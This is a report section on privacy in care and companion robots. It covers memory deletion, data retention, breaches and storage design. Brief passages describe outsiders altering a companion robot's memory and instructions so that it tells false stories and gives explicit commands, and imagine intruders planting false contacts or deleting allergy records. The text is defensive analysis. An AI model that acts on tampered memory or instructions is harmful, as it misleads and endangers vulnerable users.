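The search index needs the same care as the transcript, because software can reconstruct much of a text from its embedding in the index. *Always-On Agents (2026)*, a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, says that a deletion request is only "a retrieval edit" if it does not reach every derived copy. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind (2026)* adds that deleted information can reappear if the system has reused or rephrased it in another conversation.

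Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how much data remains after ordinary deletion. They planted secrets such as door codes in long test conversations, had language models write memories from them, and then deleted the original messages. An attacker who had the current encryption keys and every file, including old copies, recovered 70 of the 71 secrets. Encrypting each message with a separate key and destroying that key when the message was deleted still left 67 secrets recoverable, because the models had copied them into other entries. mem0, a widely used memory program, wrote the text of a deleted memory into its history file.

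One deletion method encrypts each stored entry with a key computed from the keys of everything in the model's input when it wrote the entry. Destroying the key to one message then makes everything derived from that message unreadable, including copies in backups. In a test of this method, an attacker recovered none of 71 secrets.

This method also deletes harmless memories. If a memory draws on *f* utterances and the user deletes a random share *p* of all her utterances, the memory survives with a probability of about (1 − *p*)^*f*. When *p* is 1%, a memory based on four utterances has a 96% chance of surviving, compared with 37% for one based on 100. In the experiment, deleting 1% of utterances erased 3.8% of memories written from four utterances at a time, but 73% of those written from whole sessions and earlier summaries. A care robot that may have to delete data should therefore write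 its memories from short stretches of conversation. It can also rewrite lost summaries from the remaining text.

Most memory programs do not act on a spoken request to delete information. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 135 such requests to six memory systems and to language models that reread the whole conversation. No system fully carried out more than two of the requests (1.5%). Several had no way to delete on request and stored "please forget this" as another remark. Another deleted facts that nobody had asked it to remove, including the user's street address.

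To meet the strict pass mark, a system had to stop giving out the fact, resist five kinds of trick question, keep unrelated memories and still be able to learn similar facts. The best system passed about half of the simpler checks on whether the fact was gone. The dialogues were also synthetic, and a robot's maker could build a proper delete function outside the conversation. The result does show that, without such a function, a robot's statement that it has forgotten something gives little assurance that it has.

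Even perfect deletion of the sentence may not protect Daniel, because his mother has probably said other things that point to the same fact, such as that he is free for lunch on Tuesdays now, has asked about borrowing money, and has bought a suit for an interview. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 456 invented secrets, each with about eight clues scattered through months of conversation. In a system that stored every remark word for word, deleting the statement itself cut correct answers from over 90% to 57–60%. When the researchers gave the same model the remaining clues directly, it still worked out 96–99% of the secrets.

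After ten more remarks, chosen by a language model, were deleted, between 39% and 76% of the secrets could still be recovered across five memory designs. Zhang and colleagues planted these clues deliberately, so a passing remark in real life may leave weaker clues. Even so, a company cannot prove that it has deleted information by asking the robot about it and getting no answer.

The robot's maker could handle a deletion request in stages. The robot would stop using the information at once, and the maker would delete the working copies after a week, which gives the user time to undo a mistake. The maker would then tell the user when the last backup expires. Britain's data-protection regulator accepts that backups may take longer to clear if the organisation puts the data "beyond use" in the meantime. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, the maker must also tell anyone who received the data about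 the deletion, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

*Privacy at Home (2020)*, an early discussion of robots and sensors for older people, points out that data a company has deleted may still influence the algorithms trained on it. Retraining a large model because one user wants a sentence removed is unrealistic. It is easier to keep family confidences out of training data, or to give users a few weeks to delete them before using them for training.

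### ElliQ's six years

Intuition Robotics keeps personal information while a customer uses ElliQ and for "at least 6 years" afterwards. The policy sets no maximum.

A customer can avoid the six-year retention period by withdrawing her consent and telling customer support. The company promises that it will then delete her information, except what it needs to comply with rules or deal with legal proceedings. If she cancels the subscription and returns the robot without mentioning consent, her record stays in place, so she or her representative should say that she is withdrawing it. Withdrawing consent is also better than requesting deletion under the policy's section on users' rights, because those rights apply only where local law grants them.

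The GDPR's storage-limitation rule (Article 5) lets an organisation keep data in identifiable form only as long as its purposes require. As with consent, this report uses the rule only as a benchmark for ElliQ. There could be several reasons to keep some data after a subscription ends, but few of them would require keeping the user's conversations with the robot.

Tax and accounting rules can justify keeping invoices for years. Possible legal claims are a stronger reason to keep records. ElliQ's terms apply New York law, which generally allows six years to sue for breach of contract, and this may explain the figure. The company also needs a log of what data it sent to whom, because it promises users a list of disclosures. Neither purpose requires keeping every remark a user makes, such as a complaint about a sore hip. If someone threatens to sue, the company can preserve the relevant records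 then, under its existing exception.

Product improvement is a weaker reason for keeping the data, since the company can learn from recent conversations or aggregate figures. A returning customer might be pleased that ElliQ still had her information, but the company could ask her when she leaves whether to keep it. A six-year minimum for all data would therefore probably fail the European test, while six years for payment records and a log without conversations might pass.

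The effect of the retention period is easy to underestimate. The next table is based on a hypothetical user who speaks to the robot 40 times a day for five years, with a retention policy that covers each utterance.

| | ElliQ's terms | Rolling 30-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| Utterances on file on the last day of use | 73,000 | 1,200 |
| On file a month later | 73,000 | 0 |
| On file five years later | 73,000 | 0 |
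| Age of the oldest utterance when deleted | At least 11 years | 30 days |

Under the six-year rule, most of the exposure comes after the user has stopped using ElliQ and no longer gets reminders or company from it. Her utterances spend a total of about 620,000 utterance-years on file, of which about 440,000, or 71%, fall after she stops. Under the 30-day limit, the total is about 6,000.

Forty utterances a day is an assumption, and many people say less. The seven people in Kamakura who lived with Papero-i interacted with it only about once a day, even when it talked the most. At that rate, five years of records would contain about 1,900 interactions. The ratio between the two policies stays the same because it depends only on time.

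A 30-day limit on transcripts also has a drawback. *Privacy at Home* warns that a robot that regularly deletes its data may never "get to know" the person it lives with. Keeping the short file of lasting facts suggested earlier would largely prevent this.

### A robot that learns what to forget

Instead of deleting data after a fixed time, a robot could decide which memories are worth keeping. In *Learning to Forget*, Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026) describe H²-EMV, a system they built to do this on ARMAR-7, a humanoid robot at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The system arranges the robot's experiences in a tree. The lowest level holds snapshots of what the robot sensed, and the higher levels summarise events, goals and longer periods.

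Each entry gets a default lifetime, such as 15 minutes for a snapshot or a day for a completed goal. When it runs out, a language model scores the entry's relevance:

new expiry time = old expiry time + score × default lifetime

A snapshot taken at 10:00 would expire at 10:15. If the model gave it a score of 3, the software would keep it until 11:00, while a score of 0 would allow the software to delete it. The model can also keep an entry indefinitely. It bases its scores on plain-language rules learned from the user. For example, if she asks where her keys are and the robot no longer has that information, she can tell it always to remember keys.

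Bärmann and colleagues tested the system on simulated household tasks and on 20.5 hours of recordings from the real robot. It reduced memory size by 45% and the computing needed to answer questions by 35%. Forgetting roughly halved accuracy in the first round of questions. After feedback, accuracy in the second round rose by 70%, and with shorter simulated histories it came close to matching a version that forgot nothing. The team also ran the system live for several weeks, with most of the forgetting done at night.

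H²-EMV is designed to save storage and computing power, and its rules can work against privacy. The system keeps what its user asks about. If a woman often asks whether she has taken her donepezil, this would lead it to keep more about her dementia drug, which is useful to her but also sensitive. When the system forgets an entry, it leaves a placeholder with the time range and the first line of the summary. The part that writes new summaries still has access to that line, although the part that answers questions does not. If the line is "User upset that Daniel lost his job", the most sensitive fact in the conversation remains stored after the system forgets the rest.

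A developer could adapt the method by deleting the placeholders' text and adding rules such as "do not keep what the user tells you about other people's health". Because these rules are in ordinary language, the user could read and correct them. Bärmann and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are imprecise, that a language model may apply or edit them wrongly, and that people who share a robot may disagree about what matters. Deleting data on a fixed expiry date is a cruder method, but it is easier to check.

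### Why an allergy needs its own record

A robot can also lose information that its user needs it to remember. For example, she might mention on Monday that penicillin gives her a rash, then ask on Friday what she can take for a sinus infection. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, tested whether an assistant would still remember the allergy in a case like this.

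One study examined the key-value cache, the working memory that stores a language model's conversation so far. On a device in the home, this cache can grow larger than the model itself within a month, so the software has to compress it by discarding parts. Earlier tests compressed the conversation with the user's question already in it, so the software could use the question to choose what to keep. In real use, the software has to compress the conversation before the user asks the question, which may come days later.

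Zhu and colleagues wrote 100 conversations of 30 exchanges each. The user mentioned two important facts, such as an allergy, a medicine or an emergency contact, among requests about weather and shopping. With the full memory cache, the assistant recalled 97% of these facts. When the software kept only 20% of the cache, chosen without access to the question, the assistant recalled between 0% and 1% with each of five compression methods.

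Each conversation filled about 161 blocks of memory, and the 20% limit allowed the software to keep 32. The opening and the latest exchanges took up about 25 of those, which left about seven for everything else. The best method ranked the blocks that held the facts between 16th and 59th, so it kept none of them. Recall with that method rose to 43% when the software kept 40% of the cache and to 97% when it kept 80%, but keeping 80% saved very little memory.

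In 196 of the 198 failures, the assistant asked the user to repeat the fact, and it never invented a different drug or contact. This is fairly safe if the user remembers her allergy, but someone with dementia may not, and she may be relying on the robot for that reason. The conversations followed templates and the models were small, so the percentages may differ for other assistants, but a method that has to predict which remarks will matter later will sometimes be wrong.

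The remedy is to keep safety facts in a separate store that the robot consults. When the researchers simply asked the same model to pick out and store lasting facts, recall rose to 51%. That is still far too low for allergies, half of which the model failed to recognise as worth storing. The researchers suggest that the assistant confirm each fact as it stores it, for example with "noted, allergic to penicillin", so that the user can correct it immediately.

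The user, a pharmacist or anyone else she chooses should also be able to inspect such a list and notice if something is missing. Keeping a dozen safety facts in a separate list also helps privacy, because the company then has less reason to keep years of conversation in case it includes an allergy. A compressed cache may lose the allergy, and it may keep something the user wanted deleted.

### MeBo and the visible record

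*MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (Rahman, Nasri and colleagues, 2026) presents MeBo, a voice companion that runs in a web browser and talks with older people about their lives. Users can inspect what it remembers on a dashboard, which labels each stored fact either "You said this" or "MeBo noticed" to separate what users told it from what it inferred. They can correct a memory by voice, or edit or delete it on the screen.

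With these labels, Ruth could see that an entry such as "possibly unwell" was the robot's own inference and correct it. The designers also set up MeBo's written journal so that a change to it updates the facts and conversation plans that depend on it. They do not report testing whether deleted entries also disappear from the search index and the cloud backup, where *Forget the Lineage* suggests copies would survive.

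Twenty Americans aged 66 to 78 each tried MeBo in a single 90-minute session. That was too short to build up a year of memories, so they played a fictional user, Alex, whose history the researchers had already entered, and added memories of their own. They rated the memory controls among the best features. One said of the option to delete anything, "I trust it significantly more because of that option." People may behave differently with their own secrets, and a single session with a researcher present cannot show whether they would open the dashboard in the sixth month of use.

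MeBo also lets users give relatives permission to edit the record. This is useful when a daughter knows the right date of a wedding, but a care robot should limit this permission. If a son could edit his mother's memories, he could delete her complaint that he takes money from her purse. Relatives should be able to suggest corrections, but the user or her legal representative should approve them, and the system should log each change.

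Some people, especially those with poor sight or memory, will struggle to review a screen full of entries. The robot could instead read out three or four new entries each week and ask whether to keep them. It should do so only when the user is alone, so that nobody else hears private information.

### A retention schedule

Different kinds of data stay useful for different lengths of time, so a single retention period will be too long for some and too short for others. The periods below are suggestions for a robot in a private home, and no study has tested them together. They assume that the user has agreed to the relevant function.

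| Data | Suggested period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recordings | Until the software has transcribed them | The robot works from the text; the voice adds identity and mood |
| Camera images | Seconds; after a suspected fall, until someone has dealt with it | The robot needs the position of a person, rarely the picture |
| Transcripts | 30 days | Long enough to follow up a worry or correct a mistake |
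| Names, tastes and routines | During use, with a review every year | They make the robot familiar and change slowly |
| Allergies | During use, with no automatic expiry | Losing one could cause serious harm |
| Current medicines | Until the prescription changes, plus 30 days | An outdated list is dangerous, and the doctor keeps the history |
| Single inferences, such as "possibly unwell" | Until someone explains or corrects them; at most 30 days | Old guesses can look like evidence of decline |
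| Long-term trends in sleep or movement | 12 months, as weekly figures | Gradual change takes months to show, but does not require nightly logs |
| Relatives' illnesses, debts and quarrels | The current conversation; up to seven days if the user asks for a follow-up | The relatives have not agreed, and the user seldom needs a lasting file |
| Visitors' speech | Until the robot has answered | They did not choose the robot |
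| Alerts sent to relatives | 90 days | Relatives may need to compare recent alerts |
| Log of disclosures and deletions, without their content | Six years | It lets the user and the company settle disputes |
| Backups | 30 days | A longer period would undo the limits above |

The row on relatives is the most restrictive, and some users will dislike it. A woman who is frightened for her grandson may want to talk about his addiction for months without explaining it again each time. She could keep a neutral reminder, such as "ask how things are with the family", which would give some continuity without recording his illness. If she insists on more, the robot could store the entry only on the device, as the next section discusses.

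Short retention periods can also destroy evidence. If a user tells the robot that a carer has hit her, deleting the transcript after 30 days could protect the carer. The robot should offer to save such a statement and help her contact someone she trusts. A company that receives a complaint should suspend deletion only for the relevant entries.

### When the user dies

According to its preamble, the GDPR does not apply to the data of the dead. Member states may make their own rules, and these vary widely. Denmark applies data-protection law for ten years after a death. France lets people leave instructions about their data and name someone to carry them out. In Spain, relatives and heirs can ask to see, correct or delete a dead person's data unless that person had forbidden it. In the United States, HIPAA protects health information for 50 years after death, but only if HIPAA already applied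 to it.

Inheritance law can matter as much as privacy law. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the parents of a dead 15-year-old could inherit her Facebook account, including her private messages. If a court treated a care robot's account the same way, a son could inherit his mother's conversations with the robot and read that she suspected him of stealing. She might have wanted him to inherit her house without also inheriting those conversations.

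Daniel keeps his rights after her death. The note about his lost job is still personal data about a living person, so a company cannot treat the whole record as outside the GDPR. A record of her Huntington's disease, which is hereditary, could also reveal something about his health. He may also find it easier to get a copy, because the GDPR no longer protects what she said in confidence, although national law may still do so.

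Under ElliQ's retention clause, a user's death presumably ends her use of the service and starts the six-year retention period. The default matters most after death, because the user can no longer withdraw her consent and her family may not know that her executor should ask for deletion.

Older people differ on when and how they want to share stored material with their families. One of Rahman and colleagues' participants did not want her family involved while she was alive, but called sharing material after her death "a wonderful idea". Another called his conversations "the rough draft of me" and wanted to polish them before his daughter saw them. In an earlier design workshop, a participant imagined grandchildren listening to their grandfather's stories in his own voice. These participants wanted to choose what to leave, which neither six years of storage nor automatic inheritance allows.

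Research on robots specifically is only beginning. Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is asking older people what should happen to a companion robot and the private information it holds after its owner dies (Sweatman, 2026, *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*). "We don't know the answers," she said. A wider project at the University of Manitoba is studying the data people leave behind (Macintosh, 2026, *U of M researchers studying ‘digital legacy planning’*). After learning about it, one woman was considering appointing a "digital heir".

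A care robot could ask its user to name someone to receive her stories and photographs after she dies, who need not be the relative with the app. She could mark the items she wants to pass on. After her death, the company could keep the record locked for 90 days, then release the marked items to the person she chose and delete the rest. The delay would give a grieving family time to find out that the robot has recordings of her voice. A coroner or a police investigation into abuse might require some of the data for longer.

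### When the company closes or is sold

If a company fails, its robots can stop working while the data they collected still exists. Moxie, a talking robot for children, depended on servers run by its American maker, Embodied. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round collapsed, which meant that families' robots might stop working. The company later offered software that let technically able owners run Moxie from their own computers.

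*I don't Want You to Die (2025)* discusses the Moxie case and whether makers should have to keep at least basic services going for people who have become attached to a robot. Losing a robot could be as hard for an older user as for Moxie's users, and she may be less able to set up a server to keep it running. Continuing the service conflicts with privacy, because someone must keep her memory record. Rahman and colleagues suggest separating this record from any particular model or service so that users can export it or move it elsewhere. A maker could then return the record to the user before deleting its own copy.

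A sale is more likely than a closure to leave the data in use. Under the ElliQ policy, if another company acquires Intuition Robotics or nearly all its assets, customers' personal data will be "one of the transferred assets". The company promises to tell users about the sale and "the choices you may have" by email or a prominent notice, but the clause does not guarantee that they can choose deletion. Email is a poor way to reach someone who uses a talking robot because she finds screens difficult. Relatives who appear only in the stories she tells the robot would get no notice.

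In December 2025 iRobot, which makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, filed for bankruptcy protection under a plan to pass control to Picea, its main lender and the Chinese manufacturer of its robots. Roombas are not care robots, but many of them map the homes they clean. When a buyer takes over a whole company in this way, the data can stay with the company while new owners take control of it.

Under the GDPR, the limits on how the data can be used still apply when it passes to a new owner. For example, the new owner could not use conversations collected for companionship to build insurance profiles without a new legal ground. American bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal data that would break a company's privacy policy, and a court may appoint an ombudsman to review the sale. This restriction offers little protection if the policy tells customers that a buyer will get their data.

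*Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices (2016)* describes a hypothetical child whose therapy robot's maker keeps his records until a larger company buys the maker. By then he is 30, and the buyer merges the records with everything else it knows about him. An older person would have fewer years left in which her records could be used this way, but her family's details could be used for just as long. The best protection is to delete most of the record before anyone offers to buy the company.

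### When the robot changes hands

When a user no longer needs a robot, the family may sell it, or a welfare office may clean a robot doll and give it to the next person on the list. The robot may still hold Wi-Fi passwords, photographs, a map of the home or a login to the former user's account. If the login still works, the new user might hear the former user's medication reminders, or the former user's daughter might get alerts about the new user.

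Deleting all the data may require both resetting the robot and closing the account, because a factory reset may leave the record on the company's servers and closing the account may leave files on the device. A reset can also fail to erase everything on the device. In 2021, Dennis Giese and Guevara Noubir of Northeastern University examined 86 second-hand Amazon Echo Dot speakers. Previous owners had not reset 61% of them, and the researchers found that passwords could remain in the memory chip even after a reset. Encrypting the robot's storage mostly prevents data from surviving a reset, because the reset then only has to destroy the key.

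*Responsible Personalisation (2026)* says developers should plan for the robot's retirement, including deleting or archiving users' data and what the robot has learned from it. The plan should also include support for people who have become attached to the robot. Before a technician wipes the robot, someone should explain to the user that it is going and ask what she wants to keep.

Data from a short loan needs the same care as data from long ownership. Under ElliQ's standard terms, an eight-week trial at 40 utterances a day would leave 2,240 utterances on file for at least six years. A scheme that lends out robots should therefore require deletion in its contract with the maker, set a date for it and get written confirmation. The welfare office or family should remove the old account before the robot leaves the home, and the maker should refuse to activate the robot for a new user until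 the account has been removed.

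## Where the data is kept and how it is protected

A robot that followed the retention schedule above would still hold a month of conversation, a year of sleep figures and a current list of medicines. This record is stored either in the robot or on a company's servers. Its location largely determines who could read it without permission, and how many other people's records they could read at the same time.

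### Break-ins and misuse by staff

Here, a breach means access that nobody authorised, such as a stranger getting into a company's database. Misuse happens when an employee or contractor uses their work access for something else. Both are personal data breaches under European law, but they need different defences, because a password can keep out a stranger but not an employee who knows it.

Employees and contractors who can see recordings may misuse them. According to the Federal Trade Commission, one employee of the camera company Ring watched thousands of recordings of female customers over several months, some of them from bedrooms and bathrooms. He stopped only after a colleague noticed. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that contract workers hired to label pictures for training software had shared some of them in private social media groups. The pictures came from test versions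 of the Roomba vacuum, and one showed a woman on the toilet. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, said that the people filmed had agreed to send it data, but they are very unlikely to have expected workers to share the pictures.

A care robot's records can have more authorised readers than a robot vacuum's. They may include the maker's support staff, transcribers, welfare workers and a clinic's nurses, any of whom might live in the same town as the user. If the records show that an 82-year-old called Ruth keeps forgetting what day it is, a welfare worker who goes to her church could do her more harm with that information than a stranger in another country, who could make little use of it.

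### The Eiliko case

In October 2026, The Verge reported that the security researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read about 13 million conversations from some 68,000 Eiliko robots, apparently every one in use. Eiliko, a small companion robot made by Energize Lab, is not a care robot, and more than 31,000 of the exposed profiles belonged to children. But like a talking care robot, it converses, remembers and connects to a server over Wi-Fi.

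TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises the investigation, which found that the company's service had analysed conversations to build profiles of users. The profiles included names, birthdays, jobs, relationships and personality traits, and were stored with email addresses. One described a 52-year-old customer service worker called Lucy as kind and hardworking, and said she "has difficulty trusting family members" and "currently feels isolated". When Azdoufal searched the database for "suicide", he found passages in which users had asked about death. The service also kept photographs of children and short sound recordings at web addresses that anyone could open.

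To check the claim, a reporter for The Verge bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. When the reporter asked whether the toy shared what it heard, it answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. A language model can produce an answer like this without any information about how the company's servers work, so a robot's answer about privacy is not evidence of how the data is protected.

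Azdoufal could also change the robot's memory and instructions. After he did, it called the reporter by the wrong name and claimed that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit commands. Some safeguards still worked, and the robot advised against getting into a stranger's car.

TechSpot reports that the company would not answer questions about the exposure, so it is unclear whether anyone else got in before Azdoufal. His access shows that an outsider could read the conversations, but only the company's records could show whether a criminal had done so.

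### Other home robots and toys

Several other makers had similar weaknesses in 2025 and 2026. Azdoufal had found one in February 2026 while trying to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and to extract the token, or digital pass, that proved he owned it (Fortune, 2026). The servers accepted the token as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it.

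*Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) describes flaws in Shark vacuums and in the G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026) describes Bondu, a talking toy whose administrators' control panel was open to outsiders.

| Device | What an outsider could reach | Weak point | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiliko companion robot | Conversations, profiles, recordings and the robot's memory | Not described in detail; some files were at public web addresses | TechSpot |
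| DJI Romo vacuum | Live cameras, microphones and floor plans | The servers accepted one owner's token for thousands of robots | Fortune |
| Shark vacuum | Controls and, on some models, the live camera, home map and Wi-Fi password | A digital certificate taken from one vacuum could command others | Modern Robotics & A.I. |
| Bondu toy | Every conversation | An exposed control panel | Thacker |
| Unitree G1 | Movement, cameras and speakers | The robot took set-up messages from anyone within Bluetooth range | Modern Robotics & A.I. |

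The usual fault in these cases was in authorisation, the step where a system checks what a person may do after confirming who they are. In most of them, the attacker did not have to break any encryption. DJI's servers confirmed that Azdoufal was a genuine customer but did not check which vacuum was his. A care robot with the same fault would let one user's daughter open every other user's records.

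The researcher who found the Shark flaw counted about 674,000 vacuums that gave the kind of reply linked to the command feature, but he took control only of a machine he had bought himself. The researcher who found the G1 flaw said that one hacked robot could infect the next, but tested this on only two robots in one room.

These cases also don't show how common such faults are, because people publish the flaws they find but rarely report on robots that pass inspection. An audit for the Mozilla Foundation (2025) is better evidence. The security firm 7ASecurity tried to hack ten popular connected toys and found "widespread security and privacy weaknesses". However, ten toys chosen for their popularity are a small sample, and companion robots for older people may be better or worse.

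*Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon removed some children's AI toys from its website after campaigners complained, and that brands need approval before selling such toys there and must meet extra privacy requirements. According to Fairplay, one of the groups behind the complaint, AI companions marketed to adults stayed on sale. A talking robot for an older person can collect at least as much data as a toy, and that person may be no better able than a child's parents to judge its security.

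### What an intruder could do with family details

Criminals can pretend to be relatives without a robot's data. A caller who knows nothing about the family can say "Grandma, it's me" and wait for her to supply the name. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged 25 Canadians over an alleged scheme that took more than $21 million from older people in over 40 states. The callers allegedly posed as grandchildren who had been arrested after a car crash and needed money for bail.

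A robot's memory would remove much of this guesswork. An intruder who read the robot's record of Ruth's invented week would learn that she has a daughter who usually talks to her for 25 minutes, that she owes the electricity company money, and that she is unsure of the date. A caller could then pose as the electricity company and mention a debt she really has, or pose as the pharmacy and name her new tablet. Such details are convincing because people assume that only a genuine caller could know them.

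Being able to choose whom to call may be even more useful to a fraudster than the details themselves. A searchable database like Eiliko's could let a fraudster look for people who feel isolated, distrust their families or have recently lost a husband, whereas most calls to random numbers are wasted. A person who distrusts her family is also less likely to ring her son to check the caller's story.

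Impersonation fraud is well documented, and so is an outsider's access to a companion robot's profiles. A criminal could plausibly combine the two. TechSpot writes that details like Lucy's "could help attackers" to find and manipulate victims, but it describes no case of this happening. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the Shark flaw. Such fraud would be hard to detect, however, because a victim seldom learns where the caller got her grandson's name.

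Strangers have used hijacked home robots to frighten people. In 2024, they shouted abuse through Ecovacs vacuums at owners in several American cities, Australia's ABC reported.

An intruder who can change a care robot's memory could be more dangerous than one who can only read it. For example, an intruder could add the entry "Daniel has a new phone number" to his mother's robot. When she asks the robot to ring her son, it connects her to the intruder, and she has no reason to be suspicious because she placed the call herself. An intruder could also delete the record of an allergy or change the time of a tablet from morning to night. A care robot should therefore confirm any change to a contact or medicine another way, such as by calling the son's old number. It should never pass on a request for money. Families can agree on a code word for emergencies, as long as nobody tells it to the robot.

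### One stolen robot or one open server

The average Eiliko had about 190 conversations on file (13 million divided by 68,000). The next table covers three designs, assuming a fleet of 68,000 robots for each and about 190 conversations per robot.

In the on-device design, the robot stores everything and generates its own replies. In the cloud design, the company's servers do both. The mixed design keeps the robot's memory in the home but sends each conversation to a server for the reply, and the server keeps each transcript for 30 days. If the 190 conversations were spread evenly over a year, the server would hold about 16 transcripts at any time.

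| | Thief takes one robot | Outsider gets into the server | Server stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-device | Up to 190 conversations | None | The robot keeps working |
| Mixed | Up to 190 conversations | About 1.1 million | Stored reminders continue; conversation stops |
| Cloud | None on the robot, but up to 190 if its saved login still works | About 13 million | Nearly everything stops |

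Whether the on-device design is safer also depends on how likely each event is. Suppose that each year one robot in a hundred is stolen by someone who can read its contents. Thieves would get 680 robots and about 130,000 conversations. If the company's server instead had a 1% chance of exposing all 13 million conversations that year, the average loss would also be about 130,000. Ruth's own chance of exposure would be 1% in both cases.

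The argument for keeping data at home depends on records being less likely to be exposed there than on a company's server, and there are good reasons to think they are. Most burglars who take a robot want to sell it rather than read its data. Encryption can make the disk useless to a thief, while a server has to be able to decrypt records in order to use them. A skilled attacker has reason to spend months breaking into a database of 13 million conversations, but little reason to spend even an afternoon on a robot that holds 190. The company's staff also cannot browse records that are stored only in the home.

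Storing data on the robot protects it better from strangers and the maker's staff, but less well from family and visitors, who can most easily pick the robot up. If an owner's nephew wants to know what she has said about her will, a server in another country protects her from him better than a device in her home. An older person who fears a relative more than hackers might reasonably prefer cloud storage.

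Storage at home also gives less protection if the robot stays connected. Azdoufal could see into strangers' homes through their Romo vacuums without stored recordings, because the servers let him switch on the sensors. Any company that can send commands to all its robots has a single point from which an intruder could do the same. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, published a database of known flaws in December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws (79%) allowed an attack over a network or from nearby, while only eight required someone to touch the hardware. Makers of robots that keep data on the device should therefore also limit what their servers can order the robots to do, for example by allowing them to deliver updates but not switch on the camera.

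### What storage at home costs

A robot that generates its replies on its own hardware has to use a smaller language model. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) takes up about 4 gigabytes if each parameter occupies half a byte. One with 400 billion takes up about 200 gigabytes, far more than a tabletop robot is likely to hold. Small models are good enough for reminders and simple talk, but they lose track of long conversations more easily and make more mistakes, which can matter when a user mentions chest pain in passing. The mixed design avoids this limitation by sending conversations to a larger model.

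If a robot stores everything locally and has no backup, damage to it may destroy the user's list of allergies and years of family stories. The simplest backup for allergies and medicines is a sheet of paper on the fridge. The maker could also hold an encrypted backup that only the user's key can open, so that neither intruders nor staff could read it. But a person with a failing memory may lose the key, which would make the backup useless. She could leave a printed copy of the key with a solicitor or a friend, who could then read the whole backup.

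Stored data is easy to protect if a robot is stolen. The maker can encrypt the disk and keep the key in a chip that releases it only to unaltered software. But the robot has to start by itself after a power cut, so a thief could plug it in and ask it for the information. It should require a code if it starts up on an unfamiliar Wi-Fi network.

When a robot's own software does the work that a company would otherwise do on its servers, missed updates are probably the most serious drawback. Shark's maker repaired its flaw in July 2026 by changing its cloud service, so owners did not have to install anything. Repairs on the device itself can go wrong, as happened with two Eufy vacuum models that had a flaw letting outsiders run commands on them. According to 日本時事新聞's *ロボット掃除機「Eufy」2機種に欠陥 米CISAが修正版の番号を訂正* (2026), a Japanese news report, the American cybersecurity agency CISA first advised owners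 of both models to install version 1.6.4 or later. In October it corrected this to 1.4.6 or later for the Omni C20 and 3.1.36 or later for the X10 Pro. An X10 Pro running version 2 would have met the first advice but still been vulnerable.

Few 85-year-olds will check whether their robot's software is up to date, so a care robot should install updates by itself at night and check that its reminders still work afterwards. If an update fails, it should alert a person the user has chosen.

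### What households asked for

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It’s like a pet... but my pet doesn’t collect data about me*, studied which protections people would design for a home robot. They recruited 36 people from 15 American households. One member of each household first took part in an online interview and drew a floor plan of the home. Between July and August 2025, the households spent 90 minutes to two hours with Temi, a wheeled robot with a screen, in a laboratory furnished like a living room.

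The participants knew that someone was steering the robot, Temi, whereas in many studies of this kind a researcher in the room controls the robot secretly. They could ask to see an idea acted out, such as the robot leaving the room. Each household marked on its floor plan where the robot might go. The researchers then described at least two situations, one about data and one about privacy between the people in the home. In one of them, a woman called Anna is pacing her room at night and asks a passing robot to remind her at seven to order balloons for Emma's surprise party. The households discussed their worries, suggested designs, and then looked at the floor plan again to see whether they had changed their minds.

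Participants did not trust robots or their makers to respect the household's privacy. Their designs included:

- personal profiles that open only after the robot has checked who is asking;
- maps with rooms and times of day that are closed to the robot;
- stored data that only the people it concerns can see, with an option to keep it at home and a retention period that the user sets;
- simple sensors for routine work, a spoken command to switch on the camera, a physical cover and a clear sign when a sensor is on;
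- notifications that go only to the right person, sometimes on a phone.

The last of these would suit Anna, since Emma might hear a reminder that the robot read out at breakfast.

The study is evidence of what people want, but it did not test whether any of the designs work. Its participants also differed from typical care robot users. Their average age was 32, only two were over 60, and all of them lived with someone else, as the study required. Someone who lives alone may care less about separate profiles and more about what visitors can ask the robot. However, the older adults who worked with Xi and Oehlberg also wanted a say in a robot's privacy rules, so age may make little difference to that general preference.

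People who ask for a privacy protection may not use it. Li and colleagues found that whether households would adopt their own designs depended on how useful the robot was, how attached they were to it, how they settled disagreements, and how they expected to feel after living with it for a long time. Someone might ask for a camera cover in a laboratory study, then leave it open from the second week at home because opening it each time is a nuisance. Protections that need no daily effort are therefore more useful than their popularity in such a study suggests.

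### Sensors that see less

A depth camera measures how far away each point in a room is, so it records the shape of a person but not the details of her face or the words on a letter she is holding. This is enough to detect that someone is lying on the floor, and it may be enough to judge how steadily she walks. An intruder who obtained the recording would see a grey figure. The people with dementia and carers in the survey described earlier mostly accepted this kind of sensing.

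"Infrared" can mean several things, so a buyer should ask which type of device the robot uses. An infrared motion sensor detects only that something warm has moved. A thermal camera shows a blurred outline of body heat. A night-vision camera also uses infrared light, but its pictures can show a face clearly in the dark.

Sensors that record less detail are also less useful. A depth camera cannot read the label on a box of tablets or show a paramedic whether the person on the floor is bleeding. It also protects a resident's dignity better than her identity. Researchers have identified people from depth recordings of the way they walk, and if the resident lives alone, no such analysis is needed because the figure in the recording is almost certainly her.

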